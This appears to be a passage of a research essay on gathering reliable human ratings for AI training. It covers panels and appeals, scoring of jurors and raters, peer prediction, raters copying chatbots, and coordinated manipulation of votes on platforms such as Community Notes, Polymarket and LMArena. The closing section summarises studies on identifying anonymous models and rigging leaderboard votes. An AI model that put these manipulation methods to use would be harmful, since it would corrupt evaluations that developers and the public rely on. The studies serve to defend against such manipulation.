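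The researchers edited the most widely supported statements into a constitution, a list of principles that a model uses to criticise and compare its own answers during training. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution. They trained one model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine kinds of social group, and the two models did about equally well in language and mathematics.

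Collective Constitutional AI collected public opinion through Polis, where participants can vote on statements or add their own but can't reply to one another. The process therefore involved very little argument, and it doesn't show what people would have accepted after hearing objections. Its influence on Anthropic's products also seems to have been modest. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights.

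OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the views of more than 1,000 people with the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. People mostly agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed some of the passages where they didn't. The criteria in OpenAI's CoVal dataset show some of the reasons behind people's preferences, but participants didn't have to defend those reasons to anyone who disagreed.

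*PolicyCraft* (2025), by Kuo, Chen and colleagues, comes closer to Wikipedia's methods. Students in two university courses wrote course policies by proposing rules, then debating and voting on how each should apply to specific cases. They reached more agreement, and produced better-supported policies, than students whose software didn't organise the discussion around cases. Course policies are much easier to settle than a chatbot's politics, but rating instructions have the same weakness as other abstract rules, because people can agree on the wording and still disagree about how it applies to a case.

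### Which AI examples deserve a discussion

When raters disagree, a developer should choose a remedy that fits the reason. Asking raters for a one-sentence explanation each time they disagree is an easy way to learn that reason.

| Why raters seem to disagree | What to do |
|---|---|
| Someone slipped or rushed | Buy two more independent judgments |
| Some raters noticed a fact or a step that others missed | Send the example to a panel |
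| Raters read the same rule differently | Send it to a panel and use the panel's reasons to rewrite the rule |
| Informed raters want different things | Keep all the votes, with a record of who cast them |

If a rater objects that an answer about ibuprofen leaves out a dangerous interaction, a panel can check whether the objection is correct. Discussion is less useful when raters disagree about which of two poems is better, because the result would mostly depend on who argues best. Some examples involve disagreements about both fact and taste, so a panel must be free to settle the facts and report that it can't agree on the rest. The developer would then keep the raters' differing views on that part.

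Each panel member should vote privately and give a reason before seeing the others' votes and reasons. The panel should then discuss the case under a time limit and vote privately again. One member should write up the result in a few sentences, including any dissent.

This routing rule misses mistakes that all the raters share, because their labels agree, but appeals can catch some of them. Raters should be able to appeal against labels on examples they judged, and so should staff who find an error while testing the model. Outsiders usually can't see the labels, but a group of pharmacists, for example, could appeal against the model's behaviour or the rule behind it, and the developer could then trace the examples responsible. An appeal should have to present new evidence or identify a specific misreading of a rule, so that persistence alone isn't enough. A fresh panel should hear it without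 knowing who brought it. If the developer kept the raters' disagreement instead of choosing one label, someone could still appeal by arguing that the question has a factual answer.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 examples and three raters spend two minutes on each. That takes 1,000 hours and costs $30,000 at $30 an hour. The developer then sends 8% of the examples, or 800, to panels of five. If each member spends 15 minutes on a case and one spends another five minutes writing the reasons, a case takes 80 minutes of paid time and costs $40, compared with $3 for an ordinary example. The panels cost $32,000, which more than doubles the total to $62,000. Sending 5% of the panels' decisions to a second panel on appeal adds only $1,600.

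The same $32,000 would buy 40 more individual judgments on each of the 800 examples. If raters are right 60% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority vote of about 40 raters is right roughly nine times in ten, and a panel would struggle to beat that. But if the right answer depends on a detail that only 20% of raters notice, the majority will almost always be wrong. A panel of five has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of including at least one person who notices the detail, though that person still has to convince the others.

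## Rewarding jurors for careful judgment

A juror has to read closely to notice a detail that 80% of the others miss, but a juror who skims gets through more cases. Platforms usually can't tell careful jurors from those who skim because they record only the vote, so most have rewarded jurors for voting the way other jurors did.

### The Tribunal stops paying

When Riot opened the League of Legends Tribunal, it promised a small amount of Influence Points, the game's currency, to jurors who voted with the majority, according to the launch announcement on Game Developer. One player put the reward at five points a case. In September 2012, Riot announced that it would stop awarding the points at the end of the month. It said its research found that the vast majority of jurors didn't come for the points, that those who came only for the points tended to be the least accurate, and that the most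 accurate jurors wanted to improve the community.

The announcement, which Moobeat reproduced, gave no figures for this. Riot also didn't explain how it knew why people had come, or what it counted as an accurate vote. If "accurate" meant matching the verdict, a thoughtful juror who often dissented would have counted as inaccurate.

Riot replaced the points with a new page, the Justice Review, where jurors could look up the outcome of every case they had judged. The page also showed their longest run of correct votes, how many toxic players they had helped to remove and how many toxic games they had prevented. Riot also planned the Halls of Justice, a public ladder of the top 1,000 jurors, with bonus points for runs of correct votes. According to Surrender at 20's *Justice Review is back!* (2012), Riot took the Justice Review down soon after launch and restored it in October with a revised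 measure of accuracy, though the ladder still wasn't ready. Riot also reset every juror's justice rating, a number that summarised their record, to 1200.

Riot had said it would measure how many people used the Tribunal, how accurate the average case was, and how efficiently the system removed toxic players. In July 2013, *Q&A with Riot's Jeffrey Lin, Ph.D.* (Cummings, 2013) reported results for the first of these measures. Removing the payment for 30 days had cut the number of voters by 10%, and the number had risen by 99% since the Justice Review went live. Lin concluded that jurors wanted to make a difference and that the currency had been the wrong motivator.

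The 10% drop is fairly good evidence that most jurors didn't need the points. The 99% rise is weaker evidence, because Lin described no comparison group and the Justice Review was new. Lin said in the same interview that new Tribunal features usually caused a brief spike in players' reports by drawing attention to the system. New features may have drawn voters too.

Neither figure measures accuracy, which was Riot's stated reason for the experiment. In a February 2013 notice that League of Balkan reposted, Riot said that staff had rarely overturned unanimous verdicts in the past 12 months. That period included months with and without the payment, and Riot didn't compare them. A month later, Lin asked players what error rate they would accept, but the passages that Khaw (2013) quotes in *League of Legends* don't give the Tribunal's actual error rate. Lin said that some innocent players had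 received warnings or temporary bans, but that none had been convicted often enough to be permanently banned since the player behavior team formed.

The new rewards had their own bias, which favored punishment. Two of the Justice Review's main statistics gave jurors credit only for punishments, because a juror who correctly pardoned an innocent player hadn't removed anyone or prevented any toxic games. Jurors could also look up the results of past cases and learn how often the verdict was "punish".

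### The fault in agreement scores

Riot kept scoring jurors on accuracy after it stopped paying them. Blackburn and Kwak describe the accuracy score and ranking as a way to encourage people to take part. A score like this provides very little information when nearly all cases end the same way, as they did in the Tribunal's last North American cases, 92.7% of which ended in punishment.

A juror who votes to punish every time, without reading anything, matches 92.7% of those verdicts. A careful juror might match 95% of the punishments and 80% of the pardons. The careful juror's agreement score is

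0.927 × 0.95 + 0.073 × 0.80 = 0.939

or 93.9%. The two jurors differ by 1.2 percentage points, and luck would hide a gap that small for a long time. Riot would have needed about 3,300 votes from each of them to be reasonably sure that the careful one was better. At 20 cases a day, that is more than five months of daily judging.

Averaging the two rates, so that pardons count as much as punishments, separates the jurors clearly:

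| Juror | Punishments matched | Pardons matched | Agreement score | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always punishes | 100% | 0% | 92.7% | 50% |
| Careful | 95% | 80% | 93.9% | 87.5% |

The average is noisy at first because a hundred cases contain only about seven pardons, so one vote on a pardoned player can move a juror's average by seven points. But a juror who always punishes will vote wrongly on all of the pardons, which a careful juror would almost never do.

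Paying jurors by this average would be a mistake, though. Pardons are so rare that matching one is worth 12.7 times as much as matching a punishment. A juror who wants the highest score should vote to pardon whenever the chance of a pardon seems higher than 7.3%, even if the player is probably guilty. The average is a useful check on which jurors are reading the files, as long as they have no reason to aim for it.

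Both scores also compare jurors with the verdict rather than the truth, so a juror who sees through a misleading case file loses points.

### Scoring the investigators in Counter-Strike

Valve's Overwatch jury used a similar score. Investigators gained points when they agreed with the great majority of others and lost points when they didn't, according to Rock Paper Shotgun. Valve gave more weight to investigators with better scores. According to the Counter-Strike Wiki, an update in June 2015 added experience points, which raise a player's profile rank, and investigators with higher scores earned more.

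Weighting votes by score helps if the majority is usually right, but it also gives more influence to any group that can form a majority, because its members gain points by confirming one another's verdicts. In *CS:GO hackers cheat Overwatch system to circumvent bans*, Rubio reports an interview with a cheater who said that hackers had built tools to influence verdicts and protect chosen accounts. The cheater wanted Valve to remove all player IDs from the case files. This is one person's account, and it doesn't cover whether the tools also raised anyone's score.

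The version that Valve began testing in August 2026 requires less work from investigators. They now answer four questions about scenes the system has flagged as suspicious, rather than watching long stretches of a match, PCGURU reports. If careful judging takes less time, jurors have less reason to rush, whatever the reward.

### Slashdot's judges of judges

Slashdot, a technology news site, gave moderators five points at a time, which they had three days to spend on raising or lowering the scores of readers' comments. Other users then marked a random selection of these decisions as "fair" or "unfair", a process called metamoderation. Anyone whose account was among the oldest 92.5% could metamoderate, according to Slashdot's *Moderation and Metamoderation*. The results could change a moderator's karma, the reputation score that determined who got to moderate.

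Lampe and Resnick, in *Slash(dot) and Burn*, studied two months of Slashdot's logs from 2003, in which users made 293,608 moderations and 1,576,937 metamoderations. Each moderation therefore got more than five reviews on average. Slashdot could get this many reviews because each took only a click or two. Metamoderators agreed with the moderator in 92% of reviews. Agreement was 94% on decisions to raise a comment's score but only 77% on decisions to lower one. Only 453 moderators, about 2% of the total, had more than half of their reviews go against them.

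Metamoderation could therefore identify the few moderators whom most others thought unfair, but it did much less to correct comments' scores. Even when at least two-thirds of reviewers called a decision unfair, another moderator reversed it only 34% of the time if it had raised the comment's score, and 40% of the time if it had lowered the score.

The 92% figure has the same weakness as the Tribunal's accuracy score, since a metamoderator who clicked "fair" every time would have agreed with most of the others. Slashdot also encouraged metamoderators to be lenient about small things, such as whether a comment was "Insightful" or "Informative". They saw the moderator's decision before forming their own opinion, which probably made them more inclined to accept it. Hiding the decision would have given a better test, but each review would have taken longer.

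Karma was easy to earn by other means. TurnKey Linux's *An experiment* describes posting seven comments designed to please moderators. Six received the maximum score, and the poster's karma rose from neutral to excellent in 48 hours. Since karma decided who moderated, users could become moderators by writing popular comments.

### Audits on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asks experienced users to review posts and awards badges for large numbers of reviews. Some users, nicknamed robo-reviewers, collected the badges by approving everything. The site responded by mixing audits in with the real work. These are gold cases, or posts with a known outcome. A reviewer who approves spam that the site has already deleted immediately gets a warning, and repeated failures lead to a temporary ban from reviewing.

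Audits avoid the base-rate problem because the site chooses what share of them are bad posts. If half are bad, someone who approves everything fails half the audits, however rare bad posts are in the real queue.

Audits had two other problems. An audit presented an old post as a new one, so a suspicious reviewer could open the original page and see its votes or find that it was gone. A reviewer who always did this could pass the audits and still be careless with everything else. The site also picked audits automatically, partly by votes, and a popular question can still break the rules. Reviewers who correctly objected to such a question failed the audit, then complained on the site's discussion forum about being penalized for doing the job properly.

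### Impact scores in Community Notes

Community Notes contributors must build up a Rating Impact score before they can write notes. They could inflate it by waiting for each note's status and rating to match, so X doesn't count ratings made after the status is public. X also leaves contributors out of the final calculation if their past ratings matched the outcome less than about two-thirds of the time.

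These rules make careless rating unrewarding, but they also affect what people choose to rate. Ratings on notes that stay undecided earn nothing. A newcomer can therefore earn the required five points faster by rating notes on obvious scams or fake photos, where the result is easy to predict, and avoiding disputed political notes, which most need ratings from people with different views.

### Staking money on the majority

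Kleros, a dispute service that launched on the Ethereum blockchain in 2018, makes jurors risk their own money. They deposit its tokens, and the more they deposit, the more likely they are to be drawn for a case. Jurors who vote for the winning side share the fees and receive tokens taken from those who voted for the losing side.

The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people where they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two couldn't communicate. Many chose Grand Central Station at noon, because they expected others to choose it. Kleros's designers expect the truth to play the same role. A juror who can't talk to the others should assume that they will vote for what the evidence supports.

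That assumption fails when the truth is hard to see. Suppose a juror gains $15 by voting with the majority and loses $20 by voting against it, and the panel is so large that one vote hardly matters. The juror has spotted a forged receipt but thinks there is only a 30% chance that most of the others will notice. Voting honestly is worth

0.3 × $15 − 0.7 × $20 = −$9.50

on average, and voting with the expected majority is worth 0.7 × $15 − 0.3 × $20 = $4.50. The juror pays $14 for honesty. Raising the stakes makes this worse, although it also discourages people from voting without reading.

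Kleros partly remedies this by letting the losing party appeal to a larger panel. The final ruling decides which jurors gain and which lose, so the juror who spotted the forgery can profit from an honest vote if somebody points the forgery out on appeal. This only helps when the losing party is willing to pay for an appeal.

Prediction markets use a related arrangement for much larger sums. When Polymarket users disagree about whether an event happened, holders of the cryptocurrency UMA vote on it, and their voting power depends on how many tokens they hold (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026). Wealth is a poor substitute for a record of careful judging, and tying votes to tokens encourages people to buy votes. *Private Dispute Resolution on Ethereum* proposes voting by reputation instead, to reward people who behave honestly "as opposed to favouring the wealthy".

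A lab experiment in the AEA RCT Registry, *Improve Truthful Revelation using Blockchain Features* (2026), tests whether a bigger deposit makes people more truthful by comparing high and low collateral. It also varies how often a participant's report gets corrupted on its way to the poll, since random errors can make an honest juror lose a deposit.

### Peer prediction

Economists have looked for a way to reward honest reports when nobody can check them against a known answer. In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, which pays people according to how well their report predicts somebody else's report on the same thing. If you found a hotel dirty, the next guest is more likely than usual to find it dirty too, so your honest report helps predict theirs.

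Paying raters to agree can fail because they can predict each other perfectly without looking at the answers. Suppose two raters check AI answers for a broken safety rule. Half the answers break it, and a careful rater is right 90% of the time. If the developer pays $1 whenever the raters match, two careful raters match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²) and earn an average of 82 cents each per answer. Two raters who mark everything "fine" each earn the full dollar. Neither gains by changing, so this is an equilibrium. It is uninformative because the labels don't depend on the answers.

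Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh published a fix in 2013. The developer still pays $1 when two raters give the same answer the same label, but deducts $1 if the first rater's label on one answer matches the second rater's label on a different answer. Honest raters agree more often about the same answer than about two unrelated ones, so they earn money on average, while people who always give the same label match equally often on both and average nothing.

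| What both raters do | Match on the same answer | Match on different answers | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge carefully | 82% | 50% | $0.32 |
| Mark everything "fine" | 100% | 100% | $0 |
| Flip a coin | 50% | 50% | $0 |
| Copy the same chatbot | 100% | 50% | $0.50 |

The lazy equilibrium still exists after the correction. If the other rater marks everything "fine", you earn nothing on average whatever you do, so you have no reason to start reading. But raters who are all careful now earn more than raters who are all lazy, so raters have a reason to prefer the honest equilibrium.

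The reward also shrinks when most cases have the same answer. If 92.7% of cases do, as in the Tribunal, two careful jurors who are still 90% accurate would give matching answers 82% of the time on the same case and 73% of the time on different cases. Their payment falls from 32 cents to about 9, which may not be enough to justify reading the chat from five matches.

The last row of the table shows the most serious problem. The chatbot flags half the answers and always gives both raters the same label. Because its labels vary from answer to answer, the correction can't distinguish them from careful judgments, and two people who copy it earn more than two who think for themselves. Judging answers by length would work just as well. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) analyses this weakness and finds that if a developer can check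 some answers itself, rewarding raters only on those checks can require fewer checks than combining them with peer prediction.

People find the uninformative equilibria. In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues had online workers play a repeated game for real money. Under peer prediction, players learned to coordinate on reports that carried no information. When players were paid without peer prediction, most told the truth. Peer prediction can therefore lead people to game a task they would otherwise have done honestly. It might still be useful where honest work is tedious, since honesty took no more effort than lying in this game.

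*Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) adapts the method to the comparisons used in RLHF. A rater who prefers answer A to answer B gets a bonus if another rater prefers A to some third answer, C, and a penalty if another rater prefers B to C. If A is better, it should beat C more often than B does, so honest raters gain on average. Someone who always picks the answer on the left gains nothing. The method needs only one comparison from each rater, which suits datasets with one judgment per pair. However, it assumes that raters broadly share a ranking, so a rater whose tastes differ from the majority's would tend to collect penalties for honest choices.

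### Paying people to rate AI answers

Jurors on game platforms were volunteers, and most kept judging without the points. People who rate AI answers for a living can't be expected to work without pay, so a developer has to think more carefully about what it pays them for.

Payment per task rewards speed. At 50 cents a comparison, a rater who takes a minute earns $30 an hour, and one who decides in 15 seconds earns $120. Hourly pay removes that incentive, but companies often add time limits that bring it back. In September 2025, The Guardian reported that one contractor's time limit for rating Google's AI answers had fallen from 30 minutes a task to 15, in which raters had to read, check and rate about 500 words. A minimum time doesn't guarantee care either. One Tribunal juror, commenting on the end of the points, admitted to leaving the keyboard between cases.

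Gold cases test the work more directly, but a developer needs a fair number of them. Suppose each gold case has two possible answers, and a careful rater gets 90% of them right. If the developer used five gold cases and dismissed anyone who made a mistake, it would catch 97% of raters who guess, but would also dismiss 41% of the careful ones. With 20 gold cases and a pass mark of 15, about 99% of careful raters and 2% of guessers would pass. If one task in 20 is a gold case, the developer needs 400 tasks from each rater before deciding.

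The choice of gold cases matters as much as the number. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) recommends cases that have highly certain answers and look like ordinary work. The paper's gold cases revealed more about raters' behaviour than the usual attention checks, such as an instruction to tick a particular box. This advice fits the experience of Stack Overflow, where reviewers could recognise some audits and the site had marked others wrongly.

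Raters who use a chatbot are harder to catch. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) found that 34% of participants on a popular research platform said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended survey questions. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues estimated that about 30% of crowd workers used one to summarise a text. Asking workers not to use one and disabling copy and paste cut that share by about half. Attention checks are no longer much of an obstacle to chatbot use. Westwood (2025) built an AI survey respondent that passed 99.8% of them.

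These studies are about surveys and summaries, where a researcher can examine the writing, whereas a comparison leaves only a click. A developer could include gold cases that careful people judge correctly but common chatbots don't, such as an answer with a subtle error that most models miss. Such cases would become harder to find as models improve, and a rater with a newer model might still pass them. Asking raters for a short reason helps a little, but a chatbot can write that too.

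Developers buy human labels to learn what people think. Raters who copy a chatbot get paid for work they didn't do, and their labels reflect an existing model's preferences instead of their own. If many raters copy the same chatbot, their labels also agree unusually often, so a developer who pays bonuses for agreement will reward them for copying.

Agreement bonuses also penalize honest raters. The contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. If a developer cuts the pay of raters who often dissent, those raters can leave or learn to predict the majority.

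Suppose 80 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B. The best-fitting gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers is ln(80/20), or 1.39. If half of the other 20 raters vote for A to protect their bonus, the gap rises to ln(90/10), or 2.20. The developer sees higher agreement and concludes that the raters have become more careful, although the data have become less accurate.

Raters may also exaggerate their choices to push the model toward the behavior they want. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that any method that gives raters no reason to misreport must, in the worst case, produce a model that performs k times worse than the best available one, where k is the number of raters. The paper proposes a method based on medians, which one extreme rater can't move far. It only approximately removes the incentive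 to misreport, but its results approach the best possible as the number of raters and the amount of data grow, under some assumptions about how well the data cover the possible answers.

A developer can avoid most of these problems by paying by the hour, setting no speed target and basing bonuses only on gold cases with defensible answers. On questions of taste, the developer can check whether raters are paying attention without judging their opinions, for example by showing them the same pair again a week later with the order reversed. Someone who always picks the answer on the left will contradict themselves every time, while a careful rater may change their mind about two similar poems.

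## Protecting the vote from organised manipulation

A juror can read every case closely and still vote to protect a friend. Rewards for careful work don't prevent this, and the votes alone may not reveal it, because fifty friends protecting a cheat produce much the same voting record as fifty strangers who honestly think a player is innocent.

Brigading takes several forms, and a defence against one may do nothing about another.

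| Method | What the group does | Why it is hard to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Mass reporting | Files many complaints against one person | Real offenders attract many complaints too |
| Vote recruitment | Asks sympathisers to vote | Each voter is a real person with one account |
| Fake accounts | Votes repeatedly under different names | New accounts are cheap |
| Bought votes | Pays people to vote or act | The payment happens off the platform |
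| Wealth-weighted voting | Collects the tokens that carry votes | The rules allow it |

### Mass reporting in games

The League of Legends Tribunal used players' reports to choose whom to try, which gave groups a reason to report people they disliked. Riot Games' *Reports* (2015) acknowledges that some players reported others in retaliation. Riot said it could filter out false reports and give less weight to later reports from consistently dishonest players.

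In 2025, a Riot designer known as Phroxzon told players that reports "don't actually do anything by themselves" and that a group couldn't get a player banned by all reporting them. According to Marchoude, Phroxzon described reports as extra evidence for cases the detection system had already flagged, and as a way to find offenders it had missed.

According to Riot Games' support page, a single report triggers an automated review, and the system considers the player's report history when it sets a penalty. False reports alone can't get a player penalised, but they can expose an innocent player to more reviews. If each review had a 0.1% chance of a wrongful penalty, a player reported by a group in 50 matches would have a 4.9% chance of at least one.

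Players also coordinate for good reasons. One commenter on Riot's 2015 post described a match in which nine players agreed to report the tenth for using slurs and making threats. Riot now tells players not to ask others to file reports, and warns that constant requests could get them reported too. The rule discourages brigades, but it also applies when nine players have all seen the same abuse.

### Recruits and fake accounts on Wikipedia

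Wikipedia uses the term "canvassing" for improper vote recruitment. Its guideline lets editors tell others about a discussion if they openly send a limited number of neutral messages and don't choose recipients for their opinions. The editor who closes a discussion can discount comments from people who came because of a partisan appeal. Because closers weigh arguments, recruits also have less influence than they would in a simple vote.

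Secret recruitment is harder to detect. In 2009, the Arbitration Committee investigated a private mailing list of editors interested in Eastern Europe after somebody leaked its archive. The committee found that members had coordinated their editing and called on one another for support in disputes, and it sanctioned several of them. Without the leak, other editors would have seen only established accounts with similar views.

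Fake accounts, which Wikipedia calls sockpuppets, leave more technical evidence. A few trusted volunteers can use the CheckUser tool to compare the internet addresses and browser details behind different accounts. They used it in the Orangemoody investigation, which ended in 2015 with 381 blocked accounts and 210 deleted articles. The operators had offered to publish or protect articles about businesses and minor celebrities for money. Their customers were buying edits rather than votes, but the accounts created a similar problem because they looked like independent editors.

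When administrators can't tell whether several accounts belong to one person or to a group of recruits, they may treat the accounts as one user, so they don't have to prove who is using each one. But a newcomer who reads about a dispute elsewhere and comes to give an honest opinion can look just like a recruit.

### When votes depend on wealth

On the prediction market Polymarket, anyone can propose an outcome by putting down a deposit. Only about 1.5% of proposals are challenged, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). Holders of the cryptocurrency UMA settle these disputes by secret ballot within two to four days, and those who vote incorrectly lose some tokens.

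In March 2025, this process produced a wrong answer. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a market with about $7 million in trades on whether Ukraine would agree to a US minerals deal before April. Somebody proposed "Yes" although no qualifying agreement existed, others challenged the proposal, and the UMA vote upheld it. Cryptonewz (2025) reports that one "Yes" voter, BornTooLate.eth, had about 1.3 million tokens and was among the five largest holders taking part in UMA votes. Polymarket conceded that the result had gone against its users' expectations but refused refunds, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*.

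UMA's supporters deny that this was an attack. That wallet probably couldn't have decided the vote alone. Figures in The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* imply that its 1.3 million tokens would be 6% of the roughly 22 million in an average vote. Other holders must have agreed, or the same person had more wallets, or some voters followed a large holder to avoid losing tokens. *SoK* (2025) raises the last possibility. The ballots are secret, but Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) describes holders arguing over outcomes in an online chatroom, where they can announce how they will vote.

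A few people could control the vote if they cooperated. *SoK* found that the top five wallets held 45.6% of votes and the top 13 more than 65%, enough to pass a result. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) points out that low turnout makes this easier, because a holder needs a majority of only the tokens used to vote.

It is often unclear whether a disputed result was manipulated. Another 2025 market asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. 404 Media reports that he then attended a NATO summit in a tailored jacket and a button-up shirt, and UMA holders eventually settled on "No". The Defiant contrasts the market's $242 million in trades with the $95 million value of UMA's tokens. That comparison exaggerates the possible profit, since trading volume counts the same money each time it changes hands. But when a market's question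 is this vague, a holder who has bet on it can vote for the profitable answer and defend it as a reasonable reading.

The arguments have continued in 2026. In June, a $345 million Polymarket market on peace with Iran was stuck over the meaning of "permanent" (Dina 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*). *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna 2026) reports a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's settlement process is open to manipulation.

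Liu and colleagues argue that the central weakness is the lack of an independent check. UMA's designers expect a corrupt vote to lower the token's value, but that loss may be smaller than the attacker's profit and doesn't compensate the people who were cheated. Liu and colleagues propose letting anyone put down a deposit to send a result to a trusted reviewer, who can confiscate the stakes of voters who were objectively wrong. Their design also requires an attacker to risk at least as much money to control a vote as they could gain from it. A decentralised market may not want a trusted reviewer, but an AI developer already has staff who can fill that role.

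### Why random assignment helps

If 500 people in a pool of 100,000 agree to vote the same way, they will win an open vote that attracts 300 other voters, even if all 300 oppose them. If the platform instead draws a random panel of 100 from the pool, the panel will contain an average of 0.5 colluders. It has about a 1.4% chance of containing three or more, and practically no chance of containing a majority.

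The colluders lose their advantage because they can no longer choose where to vote. But this protection weakens if they accept invitations more often than ordinary members do. If all 500 colluders accept and only 10% of ordinary members do, colluders make up 4.8% of those available and average nearly five seats on a panel of 100. They still can't outvote a clear majority, but they could decide a close case. A group could also fill the pool with fake accounts, so random assignment works best when joining the pool takes some effort.

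With one rater per comparison, the same 500 people would supply about 0.5% of a developer's labels. If raters could choose their tasks, those 500 people might supply nearly all the labels about one politician or product. Random assignment spreads their labels across many subjects they may not care about.

### What bridging stops

Bridging, as used in Community Notes, protects votes that anyone can join in a different way. In the earlier example, 72 of 80 raters in a larger camp liked a note, but only 2 of 20 in a smaller camp did, which left its intercept at 0.35, below X's threshold of 0.40. If 500 more members of the larger camp like the note, its share of all votes rises from 74% to 96%. In the simplified arithmetic, though, the intercept rises only to 0.39, and the note stays hidden.

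Ten accounts that the formula places in the smaller camp would have a far larger effect. If all ten approve the note, the smaller camp's support rises from 10% to 40%, the intercept reaches 0.50 and the note appears. The formula infers viewpoints from past ratings, so it cannot distinguish sincere ratings from insincere ones.

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, studied this deception with X's public data. In a simulation, 100 accounts built up rating histories that spread them across most of the viewpoint scale. The researchers then estimated how many coordinated ratings would lift each recent note over the threshold. Fewer than ten ratings were enough for up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores, and for up to 31.6% of all notes below the threshold. Fewer than ten were not enough for any note that scored low enough to count as Not Helpful.

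They estimated the cost at about $30 per note, nearly all of it for phone plans to verify the accounts. They also found that a "Not Helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score, because the formula treats the rating as evidence about viewpoints and adjusts its estimate of the note's quality.

Hiding a note is easier than publishing one because opposition from a single camp can be enough. In the simplified example, nine hostile ratings from the smaller camp would push the note that 65% of each camp liked from 0.50 to just below 0.40. Laprevotte simulated both kinds of manipulation on 10,000 notes each, using accounts with an established rating history:

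| Coordinated accounts | Published notes they could hide | Undecided notes they could publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.4% | 0.2% |
| Up to 5 | 66.4% | 4.0% |
| Up to 10 | 82.9% | 18.3% |
| Up to 20 | 92.6% | 66.5% |

Many published notes score only just above the publication threshold. In Laprevotte's reconstruction of the main formula, their median intercept was 0.416. His proposal to publish notes by precedent would reduce a single account's success rate at hiding them to 5.6%, but five accounts could then publish 17.7% of undecided notes instead of 4.0%. An extra safety margin would lower the 17.7% to 11.9%, but it would also eliminate nearly half the additional notes and most of the gain in speed.

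In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) simulated 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes to test what a larger group could do to the whole system. Because the notes were simulated, the researchers knew which ones were helpful. When about 20% of raters coordinated against notes from one side, none of that side's helpful notes appeared, while the other side's were unaffected. When raters were more polarised and mostly judged their own side's notes, about 5% could be enough to suppress most of the targeted notes.

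In the simulation, X's filter for raters who often disagree with the final outcomes worked while bad raters were rare. In a version where bad raters attacked helpful notes from both sides, the filter failed once they made up about 12% of raters, because they had begun to determine the outcomes themselves.

On X, 5% of the roughly 605,000 people active each month would be about 30,000, more than most campaigns could recruit. A group with a few targets needs far fewer, as Laprevotte's figures show. But all three studies mainly test the core formula without X's full set of safeguards. The studies by Laprevotte and by Selvam and colleagues also leave out the honest raters who might respond after a note appears or disappears.

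Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* found five accounts that worked together during the 2024 UK election to protect 84 posts by Conservative politicians and party accounts. They rated 97% of the corrective notes on those posts as unhelpful, and an unusually large number of visible notes then disappeared. Some of the group's objections were correct, and Indicator couldn't establish who ran it.

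Columbia Journalism Review's *Get Noted* (2025) describes a Telegram channel that publicly asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote down a note on one of the channel owner's posts on X. The note lost its Helpful status about a day later. Reporters found at least twenty similar requests from this channel and another. Notes sometimes lose their status without any campaign, so the timing doesn't prove that subscribers caused the change.

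X now compares a note's score from all ratings with its score from contributors asked at random to rate it. If the two differ too much, the note can't appear. Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes, estimate that sampling 1% of contributors would multiply an attacker's cost by a hundred. By their figures, that comes to about $3,000 a note. A national campaign could afford that, but X also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together, which makes reusing accounts risky.

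Meta hasn't shown how well its version resists manipulation. In March 2026, the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* advised the company to keep the expansion out of countries with a history of large disinformation networks until it had evidence that its protections worked. The board also warned that a single scale of disagreement could miss ethnic, religious or linguistic divisions. A note that attacks a minority might then win support from both ends of the scale.

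### Votes on LMArena

LMArena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, runs a public vote on AI models. A user enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks one. The site uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the votes into a public ranking. Developers quote the ranking in their marketing, so both fans and companies have a reason to influence it.

Hiding the models' names gives limited protection because models have recognisable styles. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Huang, Nasr and colleagues identified the model behind an answer more than 95% of the time and estimated that about a thousand votes could noticeably change a ranking. LMArena already had bot protection and rate limits on voting, and it worked with the researchers on stronger measures, including logins.

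A model's rank also depends on its rivals' scores. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found in simulations that manipulating votes between other models worked better than waiting for the favoured model to appear. With 100 models and random pairings, any one model takes part in only 2% of contests. A check limited to votes involving the favoured model would therefore miss most of the manipulation.

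Careless votes can distort rankings too. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) found that if 10% of votes were of poor quality, they could change a model's rank by up to five places, whether the voters were malicious or just didn't care.

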